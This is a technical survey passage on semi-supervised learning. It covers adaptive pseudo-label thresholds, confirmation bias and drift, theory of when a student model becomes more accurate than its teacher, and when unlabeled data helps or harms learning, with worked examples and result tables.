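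FlexMatch (Zhang et al.) therefore lowers the threshold for classes with few confident predictions. For each class, it counts the unlabeled images predicted as that class with confidence above 0.95, then divides by the largest class's count to get a ratio r. The class threshold is 0.95 · r/(2 − r). If the largest count is 4,000 for "ship" and the count for "cat" is 2,000, r is 0.5 for cats and their threshold is about 0.32. While most images are below 0.95, FlexMatch divides by the number of those images instead, so all the thresholds start low.

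On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, FlexMatch had an error of 39.9%, compared with 46.4% for FixMatch in the same code. But on SVHN with 1,000 labels, FlexMatch had an error of 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for FixMatch. FlexMatch assumes a class with a low count is hard to learn, which makes sense only if the classes are about equally common. The house numbers in SVHN contain far more ones than nines, so the low thresholds probably let in wrong labels for the rarer digits.

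FreeMatch also adapts the overall level of the thresholds. The level starts at 0.1 for ten classes and then follows a running average of the network's confidence. If that average is 0.8, and the network gives "cat" half as much probability on average as its most frequent class, the threshold for cats is 0.4. FreeMatch's error was 5.8 percentage points lower than FlexMatch's on CIFAR-10 with one label per class, but only 1.3 points lower on ImageNet with 100 labels per class. The method relies on calibration, because a threshold based on average confidence can't separate right from wrong predictions if the network is equally confident in both.

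### Keeping every class in use

Class balancing adds a penalty when the average prediction favors some classes over others. Arazo and colleagues' penalty assumes that all classes are equally common. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.8 reduced the error from 29.6% to 13.7%. Their loss also rewards confident predictions, and the error depends on how the two terms are weighted against each other. When class balance had a weight of 0.1 and confidence a weight of 2, the error was 84.0%, not much better than the 90% expected from guessing.

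If the true classes differ in size, a penalty for uneven predictions pushes the network toward wrong labels. FreeMatch instead uses a loss term that compares the predictions on each batch with a running average of the network's own predictions, corrected for how many pseudo-labels each class receives. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes this term as a way to prevent class collapse early in training. But the running average can be wrong if the network already predicts a class too rarely.

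In text extraction, competition between categories can limit drift. In *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009) collected 16 categories of terms and 14 relations between them from a crawl of 200 million web pages. They specified which categories exclude each other, so when the program accepts "Boston" as a city, it also records it as a counterexample for "scientist". A relation such as "is the chief executive of" can hold only between a person and a company.

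To test this, they ran a version in which each category kept its initial counterexamples but received no new ones from the others. They judged 30 entries per category or relation:

| Share of correct entries | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with new counterexamples | 92% | 83% | 84% |
| All, without them | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| "Sport", with new counterexamples | 100% | 93% | 97% |
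| "Sport", without them | 90% | 67% | 27% |
| "Hobby", with new counterexamples | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| "Hobby", without them | 63% | 40% | 23% |

Competition between categories did not help with "hobby". Many sports are also hobbies, so Carlson and colleagues did not make "sport" and "hobby" mutually exclusive, and terms in one could not be used as counterexamples for the other.

McIntosh and Curran tried bagging, which runs the extraction many times from different random seed terms and combines the lists by voting. With 50 sets of correct seeds, the precision of their better algorithm rose from 90.3% to 95.1% for the first 200 terms. Over all 1,000 terms, precision stayed at 78.6%. Voting removes mistakes that depend on the seeds, but not the drift that the runs share.

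### Starting again with better pseudo-labels

Restarting training from new random weights gained half a percentage point in the Noisy Student experiments, but it does not correct the pseudo-labels. Starting with better pseudo-labels can prevent some of the mistakes.

*Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) examined early pseudo-labels by running FlexMatch on two crescent-shaped classes. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but clearly worse with two. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, FlexMatch could correct its mistakes only slightly.

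Wen and colleagues then added pseudo-labels from a clustering algorithm for five epochs. These helped most at the start of training and less when added a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. For real images, they clustered features that a network had learned without labels. Their full method improved accuracy by an average of 7% over its baseline on four datasets, in about a third of the training time. It also chose which images to label, so better starting pseudo-labels explain only part of the gain. The method stops using the cluster labels later in training because they will be wrong if the clusters do not match the classes.

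### Asking people to label chosen examples

In active learning, an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on three altered versions of MNIST. One had few images of half the digits, one consisted mostly of ambiguous digits, and one contained many near-copies of the same images. Each run started with labels for 20 randomly chosen images and ended with labels for 250.

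Uncertainty sampling chooses images for which the two most likely classes have similar probabilities. Coverage sampling chooses images that differ most from those already labeled. The table shows average accuracy over five runs with 250 labels:

| Method and choice of labels | Rare digits | Ambiguous digits | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, random | 68.9% | 82.3% | 67.8% |
| FixMatch, random | 69.0% | 71.3% | 85.1% |
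| FixMatch, uncertainty | 90.1% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| FixMatch, coverage | 90.3% | 78.2% | 92.9% |
| FlexMatch, random | 74.0% | 74.8% | 79.3% |

Coverage sampling helped FixMatch in all three cases because it selected kinds of images that the labeled set lacked. But with ambiguous digits, FixMatch remained less accurate than supervised learning on randomly chosen labeled images. Uncertainty sampling reduced its accuracy further because it selected images with no clear answer for labeling. Adaptive thresholds did not solve this problem either.

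Uncertainty sampling can also fail when the network is too inaccurate for its uncertainty estimates to be reliable. In the rare-digit test with 50 labels, FixMatch reached 38.3% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 51.2% when the examples to label were chosen at random. The tests used a small network and artificial changes to simple images, so the gains may differ in size on other tasks.

### Warning signs that need no labels

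One sign of an absorbed class is low entropy in the pseudo-label counts, meaning that a few classes receive most of the pseudo-labels. Gilhuber and colleagues found much lower entropy for the version of MNIST with rare digits than for ordinary MNIST. But correct pseudo-labels also have low entropy if the classes are unbalanced, as when 90% of emails are genuine. Someone who knows the true class shares can instead compare the counts with them. In the co-training equations, accuracy peaks when c + o = 1, which for equally common classes is when half of all examples have a positive label, and a practitioner could stop at that point without checking any labels.

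To detect drift, McIntosh and Curran check whether a new term is more similar to the earliest terms on the list or to the most recent ones. For example, "Tulip" resembles the recent additions "Iris" and "Rose" more than the original names "Mary" and "Susan". Filtering terms this way increased precision by about ten percentage points late in the process. The filter relies on the early terms being right, so it would fail if the seeds were bad.

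Results that change with the seeds are another warning. When McIntosh and Curran changed the seed terms, the first 100 terms from one algorithm overlapped by only 18% on average. Low overlap shows how much the result depends on the seeds, but it does not prove that the terms are wrong, since two lists can contain different correct terms.

Training on a pseudo-label raises confidence in it whether or not it is right, so rising confidence is not a sign of correctness. On the ambiguous digits, with 200 or fewer labels, over 40% of the pseudo-labels that passed FixMatch's threshold of 0.95 were wrong. Agreement is not a sign of correctness either. Carlson and colleagues warn that such methods often produce an "internally consistent, but nevertheless incorrect" set of results. In the last row of the co-training table for η = 0.1, every example has a positive label and no disagreement remains,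 but accuracy is 50%.

Even accurate pseudo-labels can be misleading. In the test with near-copies, a larger share of the accepted pseudo-labels was correct than on ordinary MNIST, but test accuracy was lower. The network kept reinforcing its predictions on the common forms of each digit and learned little about the rare ones. Checking only the accepted pseudo-labels would miss this problem, so the check should also include random examples that did not pass the threshold.

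## When does a student become more accurate than its labels?

A large network can fit every pseudo-label in its training set, including the wrong ones. A student that does so should be exactly as accurate as its teacher, yet students are often more accurate, as in Noisy Student on ImageNet. In co-training, this can happen because the teacher and student use different views, so the teacher's mistakes can appear random in the student's view. This explanation fails when both see the same input, because the teacher consistently makes the same mistake on the same kind of example and the student has enough information to reproduce it.

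A student can improve on its teacher in two ways. Suppose a teacher labels 600 of 1,000 examples and gets 60 wrong. If the student makes only 30 mistakes on those 600, the improvement is called pseudo-label correction. The student had no labels for the other 400, so its accuracy there depends on how well it generalizes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call good performance on these examples coverage expansion.

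### Why keeping an error is expensive

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains pseudo-label correction with a version of the expansion condition from co-training. Two examples are neighbors if small alterations can turn both into the same input. For instance, if shifts of up to four pixels are allowed, photographs of a cat at positions 0 and 6 are neighbors because the cat in each can be moved to position 3. A class expands by a factor of c if, for every small group of its examples, the group and its neighbors together are at least c times as large as the group alone.

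The argument has four steps:

1. The teacher mislabels a small part of a class.
2. By expansion, these examples have many correctly labeled neighbors.
3. A consistent student gives neighbors the same label, so if it keeps a wrong label, it must also give that label to the correctly labeled neighbors.
4. Each error it keeps therefore causes several new mismatches with the pseudo-labels, and the student fits them better by giving up the error.

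For example, suppose a teacher mislabels ten of 100 cat photographs as dogs. With c = 5, any group of up to ten photographs has a neighborhood at least five times its size.

| Wrong labels the student keeps | Wrong labels it contradicts | Correct labels it contradicts, at least | Total mismatches, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

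The consistent student with the fewest mismatches is right about all 100 cats, even though it disagrees with ten of its training labels.

An inconsistent student can still copy all 100 labels with no mismatches, so training must also reward consistency. Wei and colleagues analyze a student that minimizes

(c + 1)/(c − 1) · (disagreement with the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) · (inconsistency),

where inconsistency is the share of examples whose predicted label changes under at least one permitted alteration. For c = 5, the weights are 1.5 and 2.5. If every class is like the cats, the correct student scores 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Expansion forces a student that copies the teacher to be inconsistent on at least 8% of examples, so its score is at least 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.20.

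Their theorem bounds the error of the best student by

2/(c − 1) · (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where μ is the share of examples for which a permitted alteration changes the true label. If the teacher's error is 10% and μ is zero, the student's is at most 5% for c = 5, and at most 10% for c = 3, which is no improvement. The theorem therefore requires c to be above 3. It also requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of every class. If alterations change the true label of 1% of examples, the bound for c = 5 rises from 5% to 7.5%.

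These conditions hold for some simple distributions. Wei and colleagues show that when classes are bell-shaped and the alteration is a suitable size, groups of up to 16% of a class expand by a factor of 6. If a teacher is wrong on 16% of each class, its student could then have an error of at most 6.4%, plus the μ term.

Expansion applies to all the inputs that could occur, not to the training set. In the bell-curve example with 1,000 dimensions, two random members of a class are about 1.4 units apart, but inputs only count as neighbors if they are within about 0.1 of each other. The training set would contain practically no neighbors, so the network has to generalize across the gaps. Wei and colleagues looked for neighbors outside a training set by searching the images that a generative model could produce. They found correctly classified neighbors for misclassified images, whereas the closest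 matches among 100,000 training images were much further away.

### Bounds for covered and uncovered examples

Lang and colleagues measure expansion between particular groups, such as the correctly and wrongly labeled examples of one class, and their c has a different meaning. Suppose a student is right on 80% of the correctly labeled examples. With c = 0.9, the neighbors of that 80% must include more than 72% of the wrongly labeled examples. If the student predicts the same label for neighbors, it is right on those too.

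Let α be the share of a class's pseudo-labels that are wrong, D the share that the student disagrees with, and N the share of examples on which the student does not treat neighbors alike. If D and N are small enough, the student's error on the covered examples of that class is at most

D + α(1 − 3c/2) + N · 2α/(1 − 2α).

Without expansion, we can only guarantee that the student's error is at most D + α, because the student could be wrong wherever it disagrees with a label and wherever it copies a wrong one. With α = 10%, D = 12% and N = 0, that bound is 22%. Expansion lowers the bound to 14.5% for c = 0.5 and to 8.5% for c = 0.9. Only the 8.5% bound is below the labels' 10% error rate and so guarantees that the student is more accurate than its labels.

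For uncovered examples, Lang and colleagues assume expansion toward both the correct and the wrong pseudo-labels. Let e be the student's error where it had no labels. The examples it gets wrong have neighbors with correct labels, which it must contradict. The examples it gets right have neighbors with wrong labels, which it must also contradict. The disagreement D is therefore at least

c · e(1 − α) + c · (1 − e)α.

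Solving for e gives

e ≤ (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)).

For α = 10% and D = 12%, the error is at most 2.5% if c = 1 and 4.2% if c = 0.9. The case c = 1 covers Blum and Mitchell's conditionally independent views. The full theorem adds a term for inconsistency and exempts groups below a minimum size.

### From every altered copy to most of them

Wei and colleagues count a student as inconsistent on an example if at least one permitted alteration changes its prediction. Ordinary networks are often inconsistent by this definition, because such an alteration can usually be found by searching for it.

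Lang and colleagues instead use the probability that the student labels an example and a random neighbor differently. The student is η-robust on an example if this probability is at most η. If the two labels differ 1% of the time on average, at most 10% of examples can have a probability of disagreement above 10%. The bounds still hold when N is the share of examples that are not η-robust, even if every example has some neighbor that the student labels differently.

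In return, the data must meet a stricter condition, called robust expansion. Suppose 95% of a group's connections, weighted by probability, lead to a few examples and the other 5% lead to thousands. The group has a large neighborhood, but a student allowed to be inconsistent on a tenth of the connections could be inconsistent on all of the 5% that lead to most of it. Robust expansion requires the neighborhood to remain large after removing any such small share of connections.

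### "Incredible" and "horrible"

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a teacher based on two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. It would mislabel a review that praises an actor for playing a horrible villain.

A bag-of-words student has one weight per word. It can match every label by giving "incredible" a positive weight, "horrible" a negative weight and all other words a weight of zero. This student copies all the teacher's mistakes and has no basis for classifying a review without either word. It is also inconsistent, because replacing "horrible" with "dreadful" removes the only evidence it uses. However, a student need not copy its teacher, since a penalty on large weights can spread some of the weight to words that appear with "horrible", such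 as "boring".

The other student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Paraphrases get similar numbers, so the classifier couldn't easily separate a review containing "horrible" from a paraphrase without the word. Its predictions differed from many of the labels it had trained on.

To estimate expansion, Lang and colleagues generated the missing neighbors with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Suppose a student is right on 90% of correctly labeled reviews, and 76% of wrongly labeled reviews have a generated neighbor in that 90%. The estimate of c is 0.76/0.90 = 0.84. The theorem requires the smallest ratio over all students that training could produce. Finding it would take too much computation, so they trained students on many samples and took the smallest ratio they found.

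The following results use the worst of five training runs and tighter versions of the bounds above:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion from correct to wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with those labels | 12% | 29% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on that error | 5% | 37% |
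| Student's error where the teacher gave no label | 16% | 29% |
| Bound on that error | 37% | 33% |

The student corrected many of the teacher's labels on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones. The bounds matched this difference. On reviews the teacher had not labeled, the student did much better than guessing for both classes, although the bound for negative reviews was loose. The evidence comes from one dataset and one pair of words, and the search may have missed a group that expands less.

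### Discarding a misleading feature

A teacher that relies on a misleading feature makes systematic errors, such as calling a horse in a meadow a cow. Unlabeled data can help if the feature is unrelated to the label in that data, for example if cows and horses appear equally often on grass and sand. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei et al., 2020) studies when self-training discards such a feature.

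Their classifier adds up a useful part and a misleading part to get a score t, whose sign determines the label. Training minimizes e^(−|t|) on the unlabeled examples, a close substitute for entropy. Suppose the misleading part adds 1 to the score of half the examples and subtracts 1 from the other half, regardless of their labels:

| Score from useful features | Loss without the misleading feature | Average loss with it |
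|---|---|---|
| 0 (no evidence) | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

When the useful features give no evidence, the misleading feature makes the prediction more confident and lowers the loss. When the useful features already give fairly strong evidence, the misleading feature raises the average loss, because the loss increases more when it makes predictions less confident than it decreases when it makes them more confident. Self-training can therefore discard the misleading feature if the useful features give fairly strong evidence on enough examples.

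High accuracy alone does not guarantee that training will discard a misleading feature. Suppose 90 of 100 examples have a useful score of 3 in the right direction and ten have a useful score of 0. With the misleading feature, the classifier is right on about 95 of them. The total loss is 14.5 without the feature and 10.6 with it, so minimizing the loss favors keeping the feature. The 90 very confident examples contribute too little to the loss to outweigh the ten uncertain ones. Chen and colleagues therefore assume a gradual transition between confident and uncertain examples instead of isolated groups. They also assume well-separated classes and a starting classifier that is fairly accurate and does not rely too heavily on the misleading feature. They prove that the feature's weight shrinks toward zero under these conditions.

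In one experiment, hair color matched gender perfectly in labeled photographs of celebrities but not in the unlabeled ones. Self-training raised the accuracy of gender predictions from 81% to 88%. In another, each digit usually had its own color in the labeled images, while color was random in the unlabeled ones. When color matched the digit 95% of the time, self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When it matched 97% of the time, the starting classifier relied more on color, and self-training lowered its accuracy from 72% to 67%.

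### Examples with both easy and hard cues

In weak-to-strong generalization, a student trained on labels from a less capable teacher outperforms that teacher. Experiments with language models use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) traces the improvement to examples that contain both an easy cue, which teacher and student can use, and a hard cue, which only the student can use.

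Suppose 600 of 1,000 examples contain only the easy cue, 200 only the hard cue and 200 both. The teacher is right on 95% of the examples with an easy cue. It can't distinguish the hard-only examples, so it gives them all the same label and is right on half. The hard cue then agrees with the pseudo-label in 190 of the 200 examples with both cues and 100 of the 200 hard-only ones, or 72.5% overall, so the student can learn what the cue means. If it then classifies the hard-only examples correctly and matches the teacher on the rest, its mistakes fall from the teacher's 140 to 40. Without examples that contain both cues, the hard cue would agree with the pseudo-label only half the time, and the student would learn nothing from it.

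The process resembles co-training, with the easy and hard cues as the two views. But a flexible student could learn to recognize the examples that have only the hard cue and copy the teacher's labels for them. Shin and colleagues rule this out in their theorem with an expansion condition from Lang and colleagues, which requires these examples to have enough neighbors among those with both cues. Their account identifies which neighbors matter, but it still relies on the expansion argument.

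In simulations, a student trained on very few examples with both cues did poorly on the hard cue and sometimes got worse at the easy one. With more such examples, its accuracy rose steeply until it was close to that of the same model trained on true labels.

Shin and colleagues also propose a label-free way to find examples with both cues. They treat the teacher's low-confidence examples as hard-only, then look for confident examples that resemble them. This can fail if the teacher is uncertain for another reason, such as a blurred image.

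### Too few or too many pseudo-labels

A student can also improve because it has too few pseudo-labels to copy its teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a preprint by Zeinalpour and Najafi (September 2026), analyzes this effect without using expansion. The teacher and student are linear models with the same p features, and each is trained to find the smallest weights that fit its data exactly. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs.

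Suppose a linear model has two features, the true weights are (1, 0), and the teacher's weights are (1, 0.5). For the input (2, 0.2), the teacher predicts 2.1. A student that learns the smallest weights that fit this prediction gets (1.04, 0.10). Its weights are much closer to the true ones than the teacher's are, because the second feature is small in this input. If the student also fit the teacher's prediction for an input in a different direction, the two predictions would determine both weights, and the student would copy the teacher exactly.

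In general, the student copies the teacher exactly whenever m is at least p. With fewer inputs, it keeps only part of the teacher's weights, and on average it keeps more in directions where the inputs vary more. This helps if those directions contain more of the signal relative to the teacher's error. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and error in the same proportion and can't improve on the teacher.

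Zeinalpour and Najafi ran simulations with 400 features, whose variances fell as 1, 2^(−a), 3^(−a) and so on:

| Rate of decay, a | Variance of the label noise | Numbers of pseudo-labels with which the student beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | About 18 to 399 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | About 39 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and about 30 to 399 |

The useful range can thus include almost every number below 400 or have a gap in the middle. The advantage disappears as m approaches 400.

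They also analyzed students with more features than their teachers. Each model's features were random combinations of the original inputs, and the labels had no noise, so the teacher's errors came only from having too few features. For 400 inputs, 20 of them relevant, a teacher with 16 features and a student with 320, their formulas predict that the student improves on the teacher with about 45 to 143 pseudo-labels and again with more than about 650. In the lower range, the student filters out the teacher's error because it has few pseudo-labels, so adding too many removes the benefit. In the upper range, it filters out the error because it has a limited number of features, and adding pseudo-labels only helps.

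Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, describe a similar effect in linear models trained step by step, where the student filters out noise left by the teacher's training. The student tends to keep features that vary a lot, so this filtering offers little protection against misleading ones, such as a background of grass or sand.

### Which assumptions can be checked

| Assumption | What a check requires |
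|---|---|
| The student usually treats neighbors alike | Altered copies, but no labels |
| The student treats every neighbor alike | A search for exceptions, which can't prove that there are none |
| Alterations preserve the true label | People to compare originals with altered copies |
| The teacher is wrong on less than a third of each class | A labeled sample from each class |
| Wrongly labeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors | Labels, generated neighbors and a search for the group that expands least |
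| A misleading feature is unrelated to the label in the unlabeled data | Labels for a random sample, and knowing which feature to suspect |
| There are fewer pseudo-labels than features | A count in a linear model, but no simple equivalent in a deep network |

A labeled sample can distinguish a starting classifier that is 72% accurate from one that is 82% accurate, but the theory gives no practical cutoff between the case where self-training helped and the one where it hurt. The expansion test is also a poor way to decide whether to use a particular student, because Lang and colleagues intended it as evidence for their assumptions and it needs labels that could test the student directly.

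Directly testing whether the student is more accurate than the teacher requires labels only for examples on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 15% of examples in a two-class task, and people label a random sample of 100 of these. If the student is right on 65 and the teacher on 35, the student's error rate is about 15% × (0.65 − 0.35) = 4.5 percentage points lower than the teacher's. A random sample of 100 from all the examples would contain only about 15 disagreements, too few for a reliable comparison.

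## When does unlabeled data help, and when does it hurt?

Each method so far assumes a particular link between inputs and labels. Theorists have also studied how much unlabeled data can help in general, and Castelli and Cover gave the most favorable answer in 1995. In their setting, as Mey and Loog describe it, each class has its own distribution of inputs, and unlimited unlabeled data are enough to recover both distributions from their mixture. The learner can then place the boundary between the classes, and it needs labels only to determine which class is on which side.

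Suppose positive and negative examples are equally common and form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered two units apart. The Bayes error is 15.9%. A learner given both curves labels the right-hand one positive if the labeled positives have a higher average than the labeled negatives. If it swaps the labels, its error is 84.1%. The table compares this learner with a supervised learner that puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

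| Labeled examples, half in each class | Average error above the Bayes error, curves known | Average error above the Bayes error, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 points | 9.4 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 0.05 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 0.0003 points | 0.6 points |

Both learners confuse the two sides equally often, but the supervised one also misplaces the boundary, and that part of its error falls only in proportion to 1/n. Castelli and Cover's bound on the extra error after n labels is roughly

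(2√(η(1 − η)) · ∫√(f₁(x)f₀(x)) dx)ⁿ,

where η is the share of positive examples, and f₁ and f₀ are the densities of the two classes. The integral measures their overlap, from 0 for separate classes to 1 for identical ones. Here it is 0.61, so each additional label reduces the bound by 39%.

In *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition* (1996), Castelli and Cover varied what the learner knows. If it knows which curve belongs to which class but not how common the classes are, an unlabeled example is worth a fixed fraction of a labeled one. For the curves above, that fraction is 0.55, so 100 unlabeled examples are as useful as 55 labeled ones. If the learner doesn't know which curve belongs to which class, it needs labels, and they are exponentially more valuable than unlabeled examples.

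The fast rate also depends on how pure the clusters are. In a bound by Rigollet that Mey and Loog report, a learner that knows two equally large clusters needs about 16 times as many labels when 60% of each cluster shares a label as when 90% does. The learner must also find the clusters, and its error in locating them falls so slowly that the number of unlabeled examples has to grow exponentially with the number of labels to maintain the fast rate.

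### Knowing the inputs without a link to the labels

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied the opposite case, in which a semi-supervised learner assumes nothing about how labels depend on the input distribution. The learner knows that entire distribution, which is more than any unlabeled sample could provide. For simple classification rules on a line and smooth input distributions, they proved that this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, such as 2.

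For example, suppose every input below an unknown threshold is negative and every input above it is positive. Labeled examples show only that the threshold lies between the highest negative and the lowest positive. With 100 random labels, this gap contains about 2% of all inputs on average. A learner that puts the threshold at the highest negative example has an average error of about 1%. A learner that knows the input distribution can put the threshold where half of the gap's inputs fall on each side, which reduces the average error to about 0.5%. The first learner would need about 200 labels to match this. Even a learner that knows the input distribution cannot tell where in the gap the true threshold is.

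Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that a similar limit applies to all classes of rules and all input distributions. They also showed that under a formal version of the cluster assumption, unlabeled data reduces the number of labeled examples needed by at most a factor of about d, the number of input dimensions. That could still be a large reduction if the inputs have 100 dimensions.

This is consistent with Castelli and Cover's exponential rate because the worst case includes clusters whose labels are split almost evenly. Finding the majority label of a cluster split 51 to 49 takes thousands of labels, even if the cluster's location is known exactly.

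### Cases where the saving has no limit

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, proved a version of the conjecture for some classes of rules and disproved it for others. Which result applies depends on the class's VC-dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a line, the VC-dimension is 1, because no threshold can make the lower of two inputs positive and the higher one negative.

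If the VC-dimension is finite and the class includes the two rules that give every input the same label, the saving is at most on the order of the VC-dimension times log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. The supervised learner is allowed twice that error. If the VC-dimension is infinite, the saving can be arbitrarily large.

In their counterexample, each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label is a copy of one unknown position. Suppose that position contains a 1 in half of the inputs, while ten million other positions each contain a 1 in only 1% of inputs. A supervised learner sees three examples with the labels 1, 0 and 1. About 990 of the rare positions match all three labels by chance, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the right one. A large unlabeled sample shows which positions are rare, so a semi-supervised learner can discard them. Discarding them is safe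 because, even if one of them did determine the label, always answering 0 would be wrong only 1% of the time. A few more labels would eliminate most of the chance matches, but a longer string with more rare positions would produce new ones.

Unlabeled data can save a learner an unlimited number of labeled examples only if the supply of unlabeled data is also unlimited. If some fixed number of unlabeled examples were enough for every distribution, a supervised learner could collect that many labeled examples and ignore their labels. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) therefore argue for comparisons in which the number of labeled examples determines the number of unlabeled ones.

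### A better fit with more mistakes

These results concern the best possible use of unlabeled data, but practical methods can do worse with it than without it. Mey and Loog cite work by Cozman and Cohen on generative models, which describe how the inputs in each class are distributed. The same parameters have to fit both the labeled examples and the overall distribution of inputs. The same values are best for both if the model is correct, but if it is wrong, the values that best fit the inputs may give a worse classifier.

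Suppose the inputs form three tight groups. Half of them are at 0 and negative, a quarter are at 3 and positive, and a quarter are at 8 and positive. The modeler correctly assumes that the classes are equally common, but wrongly assumes that each is a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Based on the labels alone, the curves have their centers at 0 and 5.5, and the boundary at 2.75 makes no mistakes. Expectation-maximization then refits the curves to so many unlabeled examples that the labeled ones hardly count:

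| Round | Center of the negative curve | Center of the positive curve | Boundary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 5.78 | 3.03 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 6.42 | 3.53 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 7.79 | 4.38 | 25% |
| Final | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 25% |

The group at 3 starts slightly closer to the positive center, so the algorithm counts each of its examples as 80% positive and 20% negative. This moves the negative curve toward the group and the positive curve away from it, and in the next round the algorithm counts the group as mostly negative. The average squared distance between an example and the nearer center falls from 3.1 to 1.5, so the model fits the inputs better, but its error rises from 0% to 25%.

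More unlabeled examples would not help, and more labeled ones would help only in large numbers. If half of all examples have labels, the boundary still passes 3 in the third round, but if 90% have labels, it settles at about 2.8 and the error stays at zero.

Methods that place the boundary in a low-density region can also do harm, even when each class is a single bell curve. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with one curve centered at 0 and a wider one at 4. If the classes are equally common and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the best boundary is at about 1.7 and misclassifies 8.5% of points. Between the two centers, the density is lowest at about 2.4, where a boundary would misclassify 10.8%.

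### Gaps that only the unlabeled examples reveal

Even when the cluster assumption is true, the benefit depends on how far apart the clusters are. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, used this to explain why some analyses had found a benefit and others had not. Unlabeled data improve the learning rate if the gap between clusters is too small to detect from the labeled examples but large enough to detect from the unlabeled ones.

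As a rough example, if the inputs lie in a square with sides of length 1, neighboring points are typically about 0.1 apart among 100 labeled examples and about 0.01 apart among 10,000 unlabeled ones.

| Gap between clusters | Visible in the labeled examples | Visible in the unlabeled examples | Benefit of unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Little |
| 0.05 | No | Yes | Large |
| 0.005 | No | No | None |

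Singh and colleagues point out that for any fixed gap between clusters, enough labeled data make the unlabeled data unnecessary. An analysis that keeps the gap fixed while the number of labels grows will therefore show no improvement in the convergence rate from unlabeled data. Unlabeled data can also help when clusters overlap, because the density changes abruptly at the edge of the overlap.

The useful range shrinks in high dimensions. In d dimensions, the typical spacing of n points is about n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, the spacing is 0.63 for the 100 labeled examples and 0.40 for the 10,000 unlabeled ones, so with a hundred times as much data, the smallest detectable gap is only about 37% smaller.

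Within the useful range, the gain can be large. Singh and colleagues consider numeric labels that vary smoothly within each cluster but can jump between clusters. Mey and Loog report that in this setting the supervised error falls no faster than n^(−1/d), while the semi-supervised error can fall as n^(−2α/(2α + d)), where α measures the smoothness. With d = 3 and α = 2, reducing the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many labels with supervised learning and about 56 times as many with semi-supervised learning.

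### Ruling out incompatible rules

*A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2010) describes many such assumptions as measures of how compatible a rule is with the input distribution. For low-density separation, compatibility could be the share of inputs that are more than a certain distance from the rule's boundary. For co-training, it is the share of examples on which the classifiers for the two views agree. The learner can estimate both without labels, so it can discard incompatible rules first and use labels to choose among the rest.

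Suppose the true rule is in the class and perfectly compatible. To reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is then enough to have

(1/ε) · [ln N + ln(2/δ)]

labeled examples, where N is the number of rules with an incompatibility of at most ε. If the class has a million rules and ε and δ are both 5%, about 350 unlabeled examples are enough to do the filtering. The number of labels depends on how many rules remain:

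| Rules that remain | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 351 |
| 10,000 | 258 |
| 100 | 166 |
| 2 | 88 |

Because N appears in a logarithm, ruling out 99.99% of the rules only halves the number of labels needed. The reduction can be greater if the remaining rules are very different from each other, since a few labels can then distinguish them. Balcan and Blum show that co-training can learn a linear classifier from a single labeled example if the views are conditionally independent.

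The framework separates two reasons why unlabeled data may fail to help. If the inputs have no clusters, for instance because they are spread evenly through a ball, low-density separation can't rule out any candidate boundaries, so the learner gains nothing. If the inputs form clusters but the true boundary cuts through one of them, the learner may discard that boundary and do worse than with labels alone.

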